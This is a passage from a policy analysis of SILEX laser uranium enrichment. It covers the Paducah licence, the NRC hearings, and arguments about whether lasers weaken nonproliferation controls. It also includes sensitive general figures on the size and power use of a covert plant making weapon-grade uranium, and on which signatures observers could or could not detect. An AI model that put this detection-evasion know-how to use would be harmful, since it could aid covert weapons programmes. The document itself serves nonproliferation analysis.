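| Time from application to licence | 39 months | 17 months |
| Highest enrichment allowed | 8% U-235 | 8% U-235 |
| Enrichment capacity | 6 million SWU a year (planned) | up to 6 million SWU a year |
| What became of it | GLE gave up the licence in 2021 without building | GLE has not yet made its final investment decision |

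The Paducah figures come from Michael Goldsworthy, chief executive of Silex Systems, as quoted by World Nuclear News. He also says the licence allows GLE to make up to 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium a year from the old tails. If GLE built the full 6 million SWU of capacity, the plant could supply nearly half the enrichment American reactors use.

On paper, the second licence allows much the same plant as the first. GLE had a stronger technical case for the second because it had completed a large demonstration. The demonstration also makes the petitioners' earlier question more pressing, because a process that works is more likely to attract imitators.

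### Proliferation in the Paducah review

Will Herrick raised proliferation in the Paducah review, but it remained a minor issue. He sent *Comments of Will Herrick On Behalf of Kentucky Resources Council On GLE-PLEF-EIS* (Herrick, 2025) to the NRC on 6 October 2025, when the agency was asking what its environmental statement should cover. Herrick lives in Kentucky, and his parents worked on uranium separation during the Second World War. Two groups endorsed his comments, including the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental organisation.

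Most of Herrick's letter concerns waste, earthquakes, electricity and the market for the fuel. In a short part, he writes that SILEX has "serious proliferation issues" and that laser plants are fairly small and easier to hide than centrifuges. He recalls Khan's theft and argues that SILEX is more attractive than the technology Khan stole. He also points out that uranium at 8% is a good starting material for higher enrichment. He wanted the NRC to study proliferation and military use as foreseeable effects of the plant.

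The letter is weak evidence. Its statement about proliferation is based on a trade-magazine article, and it gives no figures for the size or power use of a laser plant. It also contains errors. Herrick equates the plant's yearly capacity of 6 million SWU with about 45 tonnes of reactor fuel, but that capacity would make about 760 tonnes at 5% enrichment. He also writes that the United States and Australia could agree to make weapon material with SILEX, which their current treaty forbids.

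A better letter might not have had much more effect. Thomasson notes that the NRC had already said that the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that requires environmental impact statements, does not require a proliferation assessment. When commenters disputed this during the APS petition, the NRC called the matter outside the petition's scope. The NRC's *GLE Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility, McCracken County, Kentucky Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) does, however, list the comments on Paducah among what staff considered before making a preliminary recommendation.

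Opponents had another opportunity in the spring of 2026, when they could ask for a hearing before the licensing board. The Kentucky Resources Council did so on 5 May. It argued that the Energy Department had no legal authority to sell GLE the depleted uranium, and that NRC staff had relied on a generic environmental study written for reactors when they should have analysed the Paducah site. TMIA's *Update on Paducah Enrichment* (2026), from a campaign group that opposes the plant, names the same two matters as the main issues, and neither concerns proliferation.

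The council did attach Herrick's letter to its request. GLE's lawyers replied that attaching a general comment doesn't turn it into a legal claim, and that a petitioner has to state the claim and support it. Against the claim about the Energy Department, they also cited a 2006 case about a centrifuge plant, in which the Commission excluded an argument because it raised "issues of international policy unrelated to the NRC's licensing criteria". That precedent applies much better to arguments about proliferation. The board would probably have had grounds to reject even a carefully argued claim that a laser plant would encourage proliferation by other countries.

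In July the board rejected requests from the council and from Michael McVicker, a Paducah resident. WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026) reports that the judges dismissed all their claims as inadmissible and found that neither had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the outcome. The council relied on a member who lives 17 miles from the site, more than three times the greatest distance that the Commission had previously accepted as close enough for an enrichment plant. McVicker had described only generally where he lived. Standing rules based on distance suit objections about leaks and accidents, which threaten neighbours most, but not objections about proliferation, because people who live near the plant are no more exposed to a foreign bomb than anyone else.

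The council appealed on 3 August. The Atomic Energy Act requires a formal hearing before the NRC licenses an enrichment plant, and the Federal Register (2026) had announced in May that an uncontested hearing would follow the staff's reviews. In that hearing, judges could have examined the staff's work without needing an opponent to raise objections. But on 26 August, while the council's appeal was still pending, the NRC's *CLI-26-12 Order* (2026) cancelled it. The commissioners instead reopened the contested case, in which the board had already turned both petitioners away, and declared that this case was the hearing the law required.

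When the NRC issued the licence in November, its chairman, Ho Nieh, did bring up security. Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026) quotes him as saying that a stronger American fuel industry "is essential to our national security". During the APS petition, a commenter had accused the NRC of a double standard because its environmental statements discussed a plant's security benefits but treated its security risks as out of scope. Nieh's remark fits that complaint, though he was speaking to the press and not making a legal finding.

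## The case that laser enrichment weakens nonproliferation controls

Critics of laser enrichment argue that one commercially successful plant would show other governments that the method works. Some would then copy it, since secrecy failed to contain earlier enrichment methods. A secret laser plant would give inspectors less to notice than a centrifuge plant does. Much of its equipment would also have ordinary civil uses, so suspicious purchases would be harder to spot. Together, these changes would make enrichment a weaker chokepoint for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

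The argument depends on other countries copying the technology, since otherwise the small size of a laser plant wouldn't matter. It also depends on laser plants being harder to find or easier to equip than centrifuge plants. Otherwise, copying them would add little to the danger that already exists.

### The cost-benefit case of 2010

Slakey and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, made the argument in *Nature* in March 2010, eight months before Slakey filed the APS petition. They predicted cheap enrichment plants so small that satellites would hardly be able to detect them, and they wanted Congress to discourage the technology. Slakey told the broadcaster NPR that both were "strongly in favor" of nuclear power, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Laser nuclear technology might pose security risk* (2010). They thought the nuclear industry could expand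 without SILEX, because the industry's size would depend on construction costs and regulation, not on the price of enrichment.

In a longer article that July, Slakey and Cohen calculated how much cheaper enrichment would save American households. They valued the enrichment used in American nuclear power at about $1.8 billion a year. If lasers halved the cost and companies passed on the whole saving, each household would save about 66 cents a month. Doubling nuclear generation would raise this to $1.32. They added 53 cents by assuming that fuel makers would do 40% more separative work to save uranium as enrichment became cheaper and natural uranium more expensive. The total is $1.85, presumably the source of the "no more than about $2 per month" in UCI News' *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky*. Slakey and Cohen thought even this was too high. SILEX's own documents forecast at most a quarter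 of the market within 15 years, which would reduce the saving to 45 cents.

The estimate is fairly convincing as an upper limit on what consumers would gain. Acton (2016), in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, points out that the most expensive supplier sets the market price of enrichment, so a cheaper process might mainly increase its owner's profits. But expressing the benefit per household makes it look smaller than it is, since 45 cents a month comes to about $600 million a year across the country. Slakey and Cohen also do not quantify the risk, so readers have to judge whether it outweighs the saving. They did not count security of supply, which is a much more prominent argument for the Paducah plant today.

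### Whether success would attract imitators

Slakey and Cohen knew that more than 20 countries had already tried laser enrichment, without much success. They argued that a technology reaches hostile states only after someone has proved it at industrial or production scale, so any delay in commercialising SILEX would be useful. *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (Loehrke and Cochran, 2012) reported that R. Scott Kemp, a former science adviser at the State Department, predicted in July 2012 that "sensitive information will leak" and that more states would become interested. In a 2015 *Economist* article that Law in Action reposted, Charles Ferguson, then head of the Federation of American Scientists, said the most important information had already leaked, namely that companies now considered laser enrichment practical.

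US officials had made a similar prediction. In *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, a debate between Raizen and Slakey about research in this field, Slakey quoted a multi-agency assessment that SILEX was likely to "renew interest in laser enrichment" among peaceful countries as well as those seeking weapons. The quotation is probably from the State Department's 1999 statement. If so, the government had foreseen the effect that worried the petitioners, even though the law did not require the statement to address it.

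These predictions come from informed people, but they are not evidence that imitation has occurred. They are more plausible for lasers than for most technologies because so many laser programmes have failed. The United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on its programme before giving up in 1999, according to Acton's chapter in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. A government considering a laser programme in 2000 had good reason to expect failure. GLE's 2025 demonstration reduced that doubt, and a profitable plant would reduce it further.

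Cohen also described how a country could come close to a bomb without intending to. In The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, she said some governments avoid nuclear power because they would have to buy fuel from the United States, Europe or Russia. Cheap enrichment would let them make their own fuel, which would also give them most of the means to build a weapon. This assumes a country with only a few reactors could afford laser enrichment, which nobody has shown.

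Snyder (2021), in *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium*, agrees that commercialisation would stimulate research around the world, and thinks it would also spread people, knowledge and equipment through more channels that are hard to monitor. But he warns against judging how dangerous the technology is by whether GLE succeeds. GLE could fail because enrichment prices were low or investors lost patience, and a government that didn't care about cost could still succeed. If GLE succeeded after decades of work, that wouldn't show that a poorer country could do the same.

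Snyder's warning weakens the case for stopping GLE. He reports that relevant research now takes place in many locations, some of it aimed at producing isotopes for cancer treatment. Blocking one American plant would remove only one of the reasons for interest in the technology.

### How centrifuges spread

Snyder counts 12 countries that use centrifuges, which matches his list if Urenco is counted as its three founding countries. Acton's chapter makes it possible to sort them roughly by how they obtained the technology.

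| Main route | Countries |
|---|---|
| Technology taken illicitly from Urenco | Iran, North Korea and Pakistan; possibly Brazil and India |
| Supply by a foreign owner of the technology | France (from Urenco); China (at least in part, from Russia) |
| National or joint government programmes | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia and the United Kingdom |

None of these countries clearly started because its government saw a profitable plant and decided to copy it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Germany set up a state-owned company to develop centrifuges in 1964 and agreed in 1970 to work with Britain and the Netherlands. Those governments were creating a commercial industry. German and American researchers had earlier exchanged results with each other and with their governments' atomic authorities, so some of the early spread came through official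 cooperation. The history of gaseous diffusion supports the critics even less. Snyder lists five countries that used it, and they are the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that military demand mattered more than commercial example.

Theft accounts for three to five of the twelve cases, and a commercial programme, Urenco, made that theft possible by bringing together valuable designs and people who understood them. Khan took the designs and had the expertise to use them, so his case doesn't fit neatly under either theft or hired skill. The history of centrifuges therefore supports Snyder's concern about people and equipment much better than the idea that profits attract imitators. Secrecy around SILEX may prove stronger, but Urenco also tried to keep its designs secret and failed.

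Kemp's later research suggests that even theft may have mattered less than critics assume. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp uses the history of centrifuges in 20 countries to argue that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s design without foreign help. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technological barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering improved. The remaining difficulty is running a research programme well, which seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. More than a dozen countries on his list developed centrifuges independently, and some of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons.

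If Kemp is right, laser enrichment could spread in the same way whether or not GLE opens a plant, as civil industry makes the necessary skills common. But his finding also implies that controls on enrichment technology had become much less effective before SILEX was ready, which leaves less for lasers to weaken. That implication is somewhat at odds with his 2012 warning that licensing Wilmington would be "a watershed moment for nuclear proliferation".

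Although there is strong evidence that enrichment technology spreads despite secrecy, the evidence that commercial success causes this spread is weak. Commercial success might still contribute to the spread of laser enrichment, because governments have had more reason to doubt that it would work than other enrichment methods.

### Fewer signs and more ordinary equipment

Slakey and Cohen reasoned that a small enough plant could escape satellite surveillance, and that a plant using little enough power would need no dedicated power supply and emit no noticeable heat. They relied on the company's claims that a SILEX plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. Science & Global Security's *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016) introduced a study by Snyder as one of three articles on technologies that could challenge existing monitoring and safeguards. NTI cites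 a 2016 study, apparently Snyder's, for the estimate that a plant smaller than a basketball court could produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon a year.

CSIS makes a more modest argument, which holds even if a laser plant is not exceptionally small. Inspectors have learned to recognise centrifuge plants by their size, electrical load, layout and machinery. A laser plant would lack many of these features and could resemble ordinary industry, so inspectors might miss it simply because it was unfamiliar. The National Interest reports that the IAEA called its experience with laser enrichment "very limited", because no declared laser plant was operating under safeguards, and warned that its guidelines were becoming obsolete. The United States could have helped by letting inspectors study GLE's test facility, but as of 2016 it had left the facility off the list of sites it offered for inspection.

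Neither side has much public evidence about how easy a laser plant would be to detect. The critics' figures come from company claims and calculations about a plant that nobody has built. In 2010 a GLE official replied that SILEX plants would have detectable signatures, but did not say what they were.

Critics also say lasers could shorten the time a country needs to make weapon material. The National Interest suggests it could take weeks instead of months but shows no calculation, and NTI argues that fewer enrichment stages could save time. This argument is weaker, because having fewer stages doesn't in itself let a plant do more separative work a year.

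The argument about equipment is stronger. According to CSIS, centrifuge programmes depend on specialised materials under tight control, whereas the main equipment for laser programmes has many civil users. Officials can therefore infer less from an order for laser equipment, because the buyer probably has an innocent reason. NTI agrees, but concedes that obtaining powerful enough lasers would remain a significant barrier for many states and that a secret programme would be difficult.

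Robert Shaw, an export control specialist, was more optimistic. He told The National Interest that much of the equipment might have to be custom-made, so an order for it would attract attention. American exporters must also seek a licence when they have reason to suspect that a sale will support a weapons programme, even if the item is not on any control list. The contrast with centrifuges may also be smaller than CSIS suggests, since Kemp argues that a country can build a basic centrifuge without materials that exporters could control. Purchases for laser enrichment are probably less revealing than purchases for centrifuges, but only by degree.

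### Controls that are slow to change

Acton is concerned about the whole system of nuclear controls, which he calls "remarkably successful" but "increasingly stressed". Finding undeclared plants, especially small centrifuge plants, was already the IAEA's biggest technical challenge when he wrote in 2016. Most meaningful improvements need approval from the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which rarely gives it. Many countries without nuclear weapons resist stricter rules, partly because the nuclear-armed states have not disarmed.

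His example is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and requires states to report trade in listed equipment. The Board endorsed the protocol in 1997 and can update the equipment list without every member state's agreement, but by 2016 it had not even considered the proposals for changing it.

This is the best support for the critics' conclusion because it doesn't require laser plants to be undetectable, only that lasers change what inspectors should look for faster than governments change the rules. Acton does not think better detection would be enough, though, because he considers responding to violations a bigger problem than detecting them. The Board found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1994, 12 years before its first nuclear test, and other governments failed to use the warning.

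### Stopping the plant or adapting the rules

Slakey and Cohen wanted the United States to hold back from laser enrichment, and they hoped that reviewing proliferation risks during licensing would itself discourage companies from investing in it. Acton calls this strategy "desist and discourage" and cites American policy on extracting plutonium from spent fuel as a precedent. That policy had mixed results. Most countries have chosen not to extract plutonium, but France, Japan, Russia and Britain went ahead.

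Acton wanted analysis before any decision. In 2009 he argued for "technological restraint", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and compared the proliferation risks of nuclear power to the harm that carbon emissions do to others. He later told The National Interest that he was "not necessarily against the technology", only against commercialising it before a full assessment. He dismissed GLE's private assessment, which reportedly had seven pages, including three of author biographies. In 2016 he still thought it was unclear whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. He mainly recommended that advanced states routinely assess how their nuclear decisions might affect proliferation elsewhere.

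The critics writing in 2026 mostly take the technology as given. CSIS says that the aim is not to halt SILEX. It wants export controls that name laser separation, inspectors trained to recognise it, early sharing of design information and a public assessment of the risks. NTI suggests tighter controls on specialised lasers and wider reporting of laser activities to the IAEA. Snyder also favours better safeguards and export controls, but he doubts that the current approach will work. Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons, such as threats to their security.

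The shift from stopping SILEX to managing it makes sense now that a large prototype has worked, since other governments would still know the result if Paducah were cancelled. Cancelling the plant would still limit how many people learn the process and how much equipment is in circulation. Slakey and Cohen had hoped that a delay would allow a thorough review and encourage manufacturers to build in safeguards. A weak market led to a delay, with 14 years between the two licences, but in 2026 CSIS was still asking for the public assessment.

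## The case that laser enrichment adds little new danger

People doubt the critics' warning for two different reasons. GE-Hitachi, which controlled GLE when it won the first licence, said that SILEX was too difficult for most countries seeking weapons to copy. Kemp's research supports a bleaker argument, that such countries can already build small, secret centrifuge plants and don't need lasers.

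### GE-Hitachi's private assessment

GE-Hitachi commissioned a panel of outside experts to assess whether SILEX would help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The company never published the panel's 2010 assessment, but a news service saw a copy. According to *Closely Held Report Discounts Proliferation Risk of Lasers for Making Nuclear Fuel* (Grossman, 2012), the panel found that laser enrichment was no more likely to spread than centrifuges. It judged SILEX "beyond the technical and possibly financial capability of most proliferation states" and of all non-state groups. The National Interest cites an expert who read the assessment and quoted its main reason, that lasers are significantly harder to master than centrifuges.

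Both sides largely agree that non-state groups could not enrich uranium with lasers. CSIS, which takes the proliferation risk seriously, also thinks terrorists could not handle uranium hexafluoride and run complex laser systems.

The claim about states is more open to challenge. Tom Clements of the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a campaign group, pointed out that Silex Systems had developed the process with only about 40 employees, 23 of them engineers or scientists with doctorates. Citing earlier work by Kemp, he added in *Laser Enrichment* (2012) that the centrifuge took decades to perfect, but 14 countries then reproduced it in one to two years on average, with 6 to 15 staff. Copying a process known to work is easier than inventing it, but Silex's employees had not built a production plant, and GLE has since spent almost two decades on the engineering.

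GE-Hitachi also disputed that laser plants would be hard to find. In August 2010, a GLE official said that SILEX plants would have detectable signatures but did not name any. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, writes in Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches* that the company said some of the signatures were classified. That is a reasonable explanation, because a secret programme could use a list of signatures to avoid detection, but it means outsiders can't check the company's claim.

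Donald Kerr, a panel member and former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, publicly rejected the view that a laser plant would be smaller and harder to detect, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser-based uranium enrichment plant sparks controversy*. He said the critics relied on marketing from the 1980s that may have exaggerated how compact the technology was. The panel had seen the actual data for the full-scale plant, which would occupy 0.5 square kilometres.

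Kerr's account is hard to reconcile with GE-Hitachi's. The company's environmental report of December 2008, which Clements quotes, listed a "small footprint" and low energy use among the expected advantages of SILEX, and said the plant would be smaller for the same separative work. Kerr's figure also seems to describe the whole site. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) puts the planned facility at 600,000 square feet, about a ninth of Kerr's figure. Acton objected that a proper review would have to consider much smaller plants anyway, like the one Khan built in Pakistan.

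### What an unpublished assessment can support

The company said it was withholding the assessment because it contained proprietary information. Its spokesman, Christopher White, defended the panel as independent and said that every expert who had seen all the data agreed with its conclusion. Kemp and Clements both doubted the panel's objectivity, according to Hilburn's *Uranium enrichment possibility at GE-Hitachi in Castle Hayne worries some nuclear scientists*.

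The panel's opinion deserves some weight, because its members had seen design information that the critics had not. But readers can't tell how large a plant the panel considered, which countries it had in mind or how far ahead it looked, and these choices could determine its conclusion. A process too hard for most countries in 2010 may not be too hard for them in 2040, and Acton told Physics Today that the challenge was to prevent leaks over the decades a plant would run.

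Acton contrasted the document's four pages of analysis with the nearly 200 pages of the Energy Department's assessment of the Bush administration's nuclear energy plan. Length is a crude test, but four pages leave little room for the questions that Acton later listed. One was whether any technical barrier would stop SILEX from making weapon-grade uranium. The company answered that the Wilmington plant would have controls to keep enrichment below 8%, but those controls would not apply to a plant that another government designs for itself.

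Secrecy need not have prevented a public summary. According to an early Department of Energy report to Congress, a 1978 law required the department to analyse the proliferation implications of advanced enrichment techniques in classified and unclassified versions. Congress's technology advisers had also asked ERDA, the department's predecessor, for a paper on laser enrichment. They wanted to know whether someone could modify a plant designed for low enrichment to reach high levels, and what signs might reveal a programme.

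Even if the panel was right, it reportedly found only that laser enrichment was no more likely to spread than centrifuges, and centrifuges did spread. Grossman notes that the comparison offers little reassurance after the surprise discoveries of a hidden plant at Qom in Iran in 2009 and another centrifuge plant in North Korea in 2010. The finding also doesn't support what Goldsworthy of Silex Systems told Australian television in 2013: "I don't think that our technology will proliferate at all." He was relying on tight security. In the same broadcast, *Nuclear Enrichment Revolution Meets Weapon Fears*, Acton (2013) replied that secrets are very hard to keep for long, especially from foreign governments. He did not know whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and he thought nobody else did either.

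By 2012 the NRC had fined GE $45,000 for security violations at its existing plant near Wilmington, and the NRC mentioned a significant lack of management attention in its report. White replied that GE had found and corrected the violations quickly, and that the NRC had said they did not affect the security of the technology.

### The energy-supply case

The developers also argued that the United States needed the plant. When it announced the 2012 licence, GE Hitachi (2012) said most of the enriched uranium used for American reactor fuel came from foreign or government-supplemented sources, and that SILEX could provide a steady domestic supply. In the 1970s American plants enriched more than 90% of the uranium for the Western world's reactors. By about 2012 domestic production was down to 16%, according to Power Magazine.

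The American position in 2026 is better but still weak. NTI says the United States imports more than 70% of its enriched uranium. The country produces 4.8 million SWU a year and uses 13 million, which would put imports at only about 63%, so some American output may be exported. The government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, which would raise demand to about 52 million SWU a year if reactors kept using fuel at the same rate. Paducah at its full licensed size would bring domestic capacity to nearly 11 million SWU a year, which would cover most of current use but only about a fifth of demand in 2050.

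Supply security is a better argument for SILEX than cheaper electricity, since household bills don't reflect the risk that a foreign supplier will cut off deliveries. But it mainly supports more American enrichment, which centrifuges could also provide. Lasers might add the ability to recover uranium from old tails, which CSIS says centrifuges can't do economically. However, the natural-grade uranium that GLE plans to make first would replace mined uranium, not the imported enrichment that supporters worry about.

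The supply case gives the United States a reason to accept some risk from the technology, but it has no bearing on how large that risk is, and its size still matters.

### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a passage from Kemp's 2014 paper, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, on how much easier enrichment had become by the 1960s. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

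The claim about the generator is plausible, because Holdren's figures for a simple weapon and for centrifuges' electricity use imply that such a plant would draw less than 200 kilowatts on average. Critics of lasers are alarmed by an estimate that a laser plant with about the same output would be smaller than a basketball court. If Kemp is right, centrifuges had already made secret enrichment possible at roughly that scale half a century earlier.

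Kemp drew on the history of past programmes and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies, which he says support his view that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges. He adds that a hidden centrifuge programme is "enormously difficult" to detect. He would try to reduce the threats that lead some governments to want nuclear weapons and to make the weapons less of a status symbol. He told MIT News that the world should treat leaders who seek nuclear weapons as outcasts, as it has treated the few who built chemical weapons.

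This suggests that lasers change little unless a laser plant is easier to build or hide than a basic centrifuge plant. If GE-Hitachi's panel was right that a SILEX plant is much harder to build, any extra danger would come mainly from its being easier to hide.

Kemp himself has not drawn this conclusion. In 2012 he told Hilburn's radio station that laser technology was highly suited to making weapons quickly and secretly. MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Principal Investigator R Kemp* describes a more open position, that lasers might reduce proliferation dangers in some ways and increase them in others, and that nobody has assessed this systematically. According to Nextgov, his 2014 paper supports keeping export controls on advanced centrifuges and on "noncentrifuge modes of nuclear proliferation". Those modes include lasers, so even on Kemp's view, controls on laser equipment might be worth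 having.

Ford comes closer to saying that SILEX itself adds little. He argues that its main attraction, efficiency, matters to companies selling fuel but hardly at all to a government making bombs. South Africa built its weapons with uranium from a process that used about 4,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, more than 25 times as much as a centrifuge. Ford grants that news of GE-Hitachi's success would revive interest in lasers, but people would still know about that success if a licence were refused.

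Ford's other example weakens his case. Before 1991 nobody looked for electromagnetic separation in Iraq because it seemed too inefficient to be worth using. Ford takes this as proof that inefficiency is no obstacle, but it also shows that inspectors can miss a method they don't expect, which is what CSIS fears about lasers.

### Replies to Kemp

Acton, citing Kemp, accepts that more countries will be able to develop enrichment on their own, but he thinks the barriers are still fairly high. He writes that enriching uranium on a meaningful scale would probably cost at least a few hundred million dollars, so trade controls still matter. That is more than ten times Kemp's figure, but Kemp's figure is for one small plant, while Acton relies on an older estimate for Iran's whole programme. Many governments could afford either sum, so the disagreement about cost weakens Kemp's argument less than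 it seems to.

By Acton's count, only 14 states operated enrichment plants in 2016. This could mean that enrichment remains difficult, or that most governments able to do it don't want to. Kemp's examples of Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges and never built weapons, favour the second explanation, but they leave open how many other governments tried and found it too hard.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees with Kemp. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he says that export controls can slow a programme by forcing a country to develop and troubleshoot its own machines, but can't stop it. He credits much of countries' restraint to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its members benefit from their neighbours' restraint and don't want an arms race. By his count, only nine members were known or suspected to have carried out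 secret nuclear work, and all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, or were persuaded to, well short of a weapon. This count makes the treaty look more successful than it has been, because it can't include North Korea, which was a member when the IAEA's board found it in breach and which later left and tested a bomb.

Jenkins also applied Kemp's argument to the talks then under way with Iran. If limits on technology are only a hurdle, he asked, should Western governments abandon a deal because Iran refused to dismantle centrifuges? The 2015 agreement used both approaches. According to Acton, it limited the number and type of Iran's centrifuges, but it also offered relief from sanctions and extended IAEA monitoring to uranium mines and the production of centrifuge parts, which no earlier arrangement had done.

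### A weaker chokepoint with or without lasers

Kemp thinks the chokepoint had largely gone by the end of the 1980s for any country able to run a research programme. On this second view, the critics were right to worry about the chokepoint but mistaken in thinking that it still worked and that lasers were the threat to it. Cancelling Paducah or keeping SILEX perfectly secret would not restore it.

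Some controls do not depend on the enrichment method. According to CSIS, a SILEX plant needs uranium hexafluoride, just as a centrifuge plant does, so inspectors who track uranium before it reaches a plant could detect either kind. CSIS says every enrichment technology needs uranium hexafluoride, but AVLIS uses uranium metal. Since 1991 the IAEA has also used satellite images and intelligence from member states to look for undeclared nuclear work. Russia has led objections to using intelligence, arguing that the United States could supply misleading information to justify an attack.

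But if governments can no longer keep the technology from spreading, they depend more on finding secret plants early enough to put pressure on the country concerned. They have sometimes found centrifuge plants in time, as at Qom. A method that made such discoveries rarer would do more damage if Kemp is right than if export controls still kept most countries from enriching uranium. His argument makes it less important whether other countries can copy SILEX, and more important whether a laser plant would be harder to find than a centrifuge plant with the same output.

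## How small and how hard to detect a laser plant would be

No commercial laser enrichment plant has operated yet, so there are no public measurements of how much space and power one needs or what traces it leaves. Critics usually quote figures from Snyder's *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016). Snyder modeled what a small military plant would need if it used condensation repression, the mechanism that SILEX probably relies on. He worked from open scientific literature, not from SILEX designs, and wrote only that SILEX "may be one example" of the technique.

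### Snyder's model plant

The plant in the model makes 32.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, which takes about 9,000 SWU. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for a first weapon, is 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. The plant would therefore make slightly more than one weapon's worth a year. In a 2021 presentation, Snyder put the plant's floor area at 300 square metres, about 70% of a basketball court, and its electricity use at less than 10 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with 50 for Urenco's centrifuges.

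Some of Snyder's assumptions favour lasers. His model uses an idealised arrangement of stages running under optimal conditions, and the electricity figure applies to one efficient layout. He claimed an energy advantage only for "imagined designs". If a real plant used five times as much electricity per SWU as his best case, it would have no energy advantage over Urenco's machines. Lasers that broke down often or missed much of the U-235 would also increase the space needed for the same output.

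Another of Snyder's assumptions may make his model overstate a laser plant's floor area and energy use. He appears to have used a separation factor of 2, the bottom of the range that Silex Systems claims, and he noted that a higher factor would reduce both. The model's estimates could therefore be too high or too low, so it is good evidence that a laser plant could be small but weak evidence for any exact size.

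### Compared with a centrifuge plant of the same output

Reports of the model tended to stress the contrast with centrifuges. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* said the laser plant could use less space and energy than a similar plant based on "almost all current centrifuge designs". Snyder was more cautious in his 2021 slides, which say that a laser plant would need less space than "most" centrifuge designs and then give Urenco's name with a question mark.

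By a rough calculation, Snyder's laser plant would be about the same size as an efficient centrifuge plant and smaller than an inefficient one. Wood and colleagues give a typical power draw of 160 watts per square metre for a centrifuge plant. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, each square metre would do about 28 SWU a year, so 9,000 SWU a year would take about 320 square metres. Less efficient centrifuges would need more room, perhaps two or three times as much at the electricity use Holdren assumes. Snyder's laser plant does 30 SWU per square metre a year.

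NTI makes the difference in size look much larger by comparing the basketball-court estimate with commercial centrifuge plants that cover tens of thousands of square metres. Most of that contrast is because the commercial plants fuel dozens of reactors and do hundreds of times as much separative work as a plant sized for one weapon a year.

The only public floor area for a real SILEX design is for the plant planned at Wilmington, which would have had 600,000 square feet for 6 million SWU a year, or about 108 SWU a year per square metre. That is more than three times the density in Snyder's model, which suggests that his plant is not unrealistically compact. The Wilmington figure is hard to apply to a small plant, though, because large plants of any kind can spread storage, maintenance and handling areas over more output. Commercial centrifuge plants with several million SWU of annual capacity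 also fit into tens of thousands of square metres, so the figure does not show that lasers save much space compared with centrifuges.

The developer's claims about size have narrowed since GE-Hitachi's 2008 environmental report. In its draft environmental statement for Paducah, the NRC reports that GLE expects its plant to cost less to build and operate than a centrifuge plant, but describes the smaller footprint and lower energy use as advantages over two earlier laser methods.

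The editors of Science & Global Security, which published Snyder's paper, wrote that the space, energy and skills required for laser enrichment "may be less" than for centrifuges, and called for a formal public assessment using actual design information.

### What an outside observer might notice

An observer looking for a secret plant could use its power demand, traces of uranium, purchases, staff and uranium supply, as well as its footprint. The table compares a laser plant with a centrifuge plant of the same output.

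| Signature | Effect of using lasers instead of centrifuges |
|---|---|
| Building size | Little change, though the building may look less distinctive |
| Power and heat | Weaker, but already faint with centrifuges |
| Traces of uranium | Unclear; possibly stronger or different |
| Purchases | Mostly weaker, though lasers are a new item to watch |
| People | Probably weaker |
| Uranium supply | Almost unchanged |

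Satellites can easily photograph a building of 300 square metres, but it is hard to tell apart from the many workshops and warehouses of that size. A centrifuge plant of 320 square metres would be about as hard to identify, so the slightly smaller building makes little difference. The loss of recognisable features that worries CSIS matters more for large plants than for small ones, because a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one weapon a year can also fit inside an ordinary building.

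Nearly all the electricity a plant uses ends up as heat, so a plant that draws less power also gives off less heat to detect. At 9,000 SWU a year, a diffusion plant would draw about 2,600 kilowatts on average, Urenco's centrifuges about 50, and Snyder's laser plant about 10. At that size, switching from diffusion to centrifuges cuts power use and heat by about 2,550 kilowatts, and switching to lasers could cut them by only another 40. Wald also describes the energy improvement from lasers as modest compared with the improvement from centrifuges.

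The uncertainty about laser efficiency hardly affects how detectable the plant's power use would be. Even at 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, ten times Snyder's best case, the plant would draw only about 100 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary businesses use.

### Traces of uranium

Enrichment plants can leave tiny uranium particles on surfaces and in the surrounding area. Inspectors collect samples, and laboratories measure the isotopes in the particles. Finding uranium enriched well above the declared level, or any enriched uranium where a country has declared no enrichment, is strong evidence of undeclared work.

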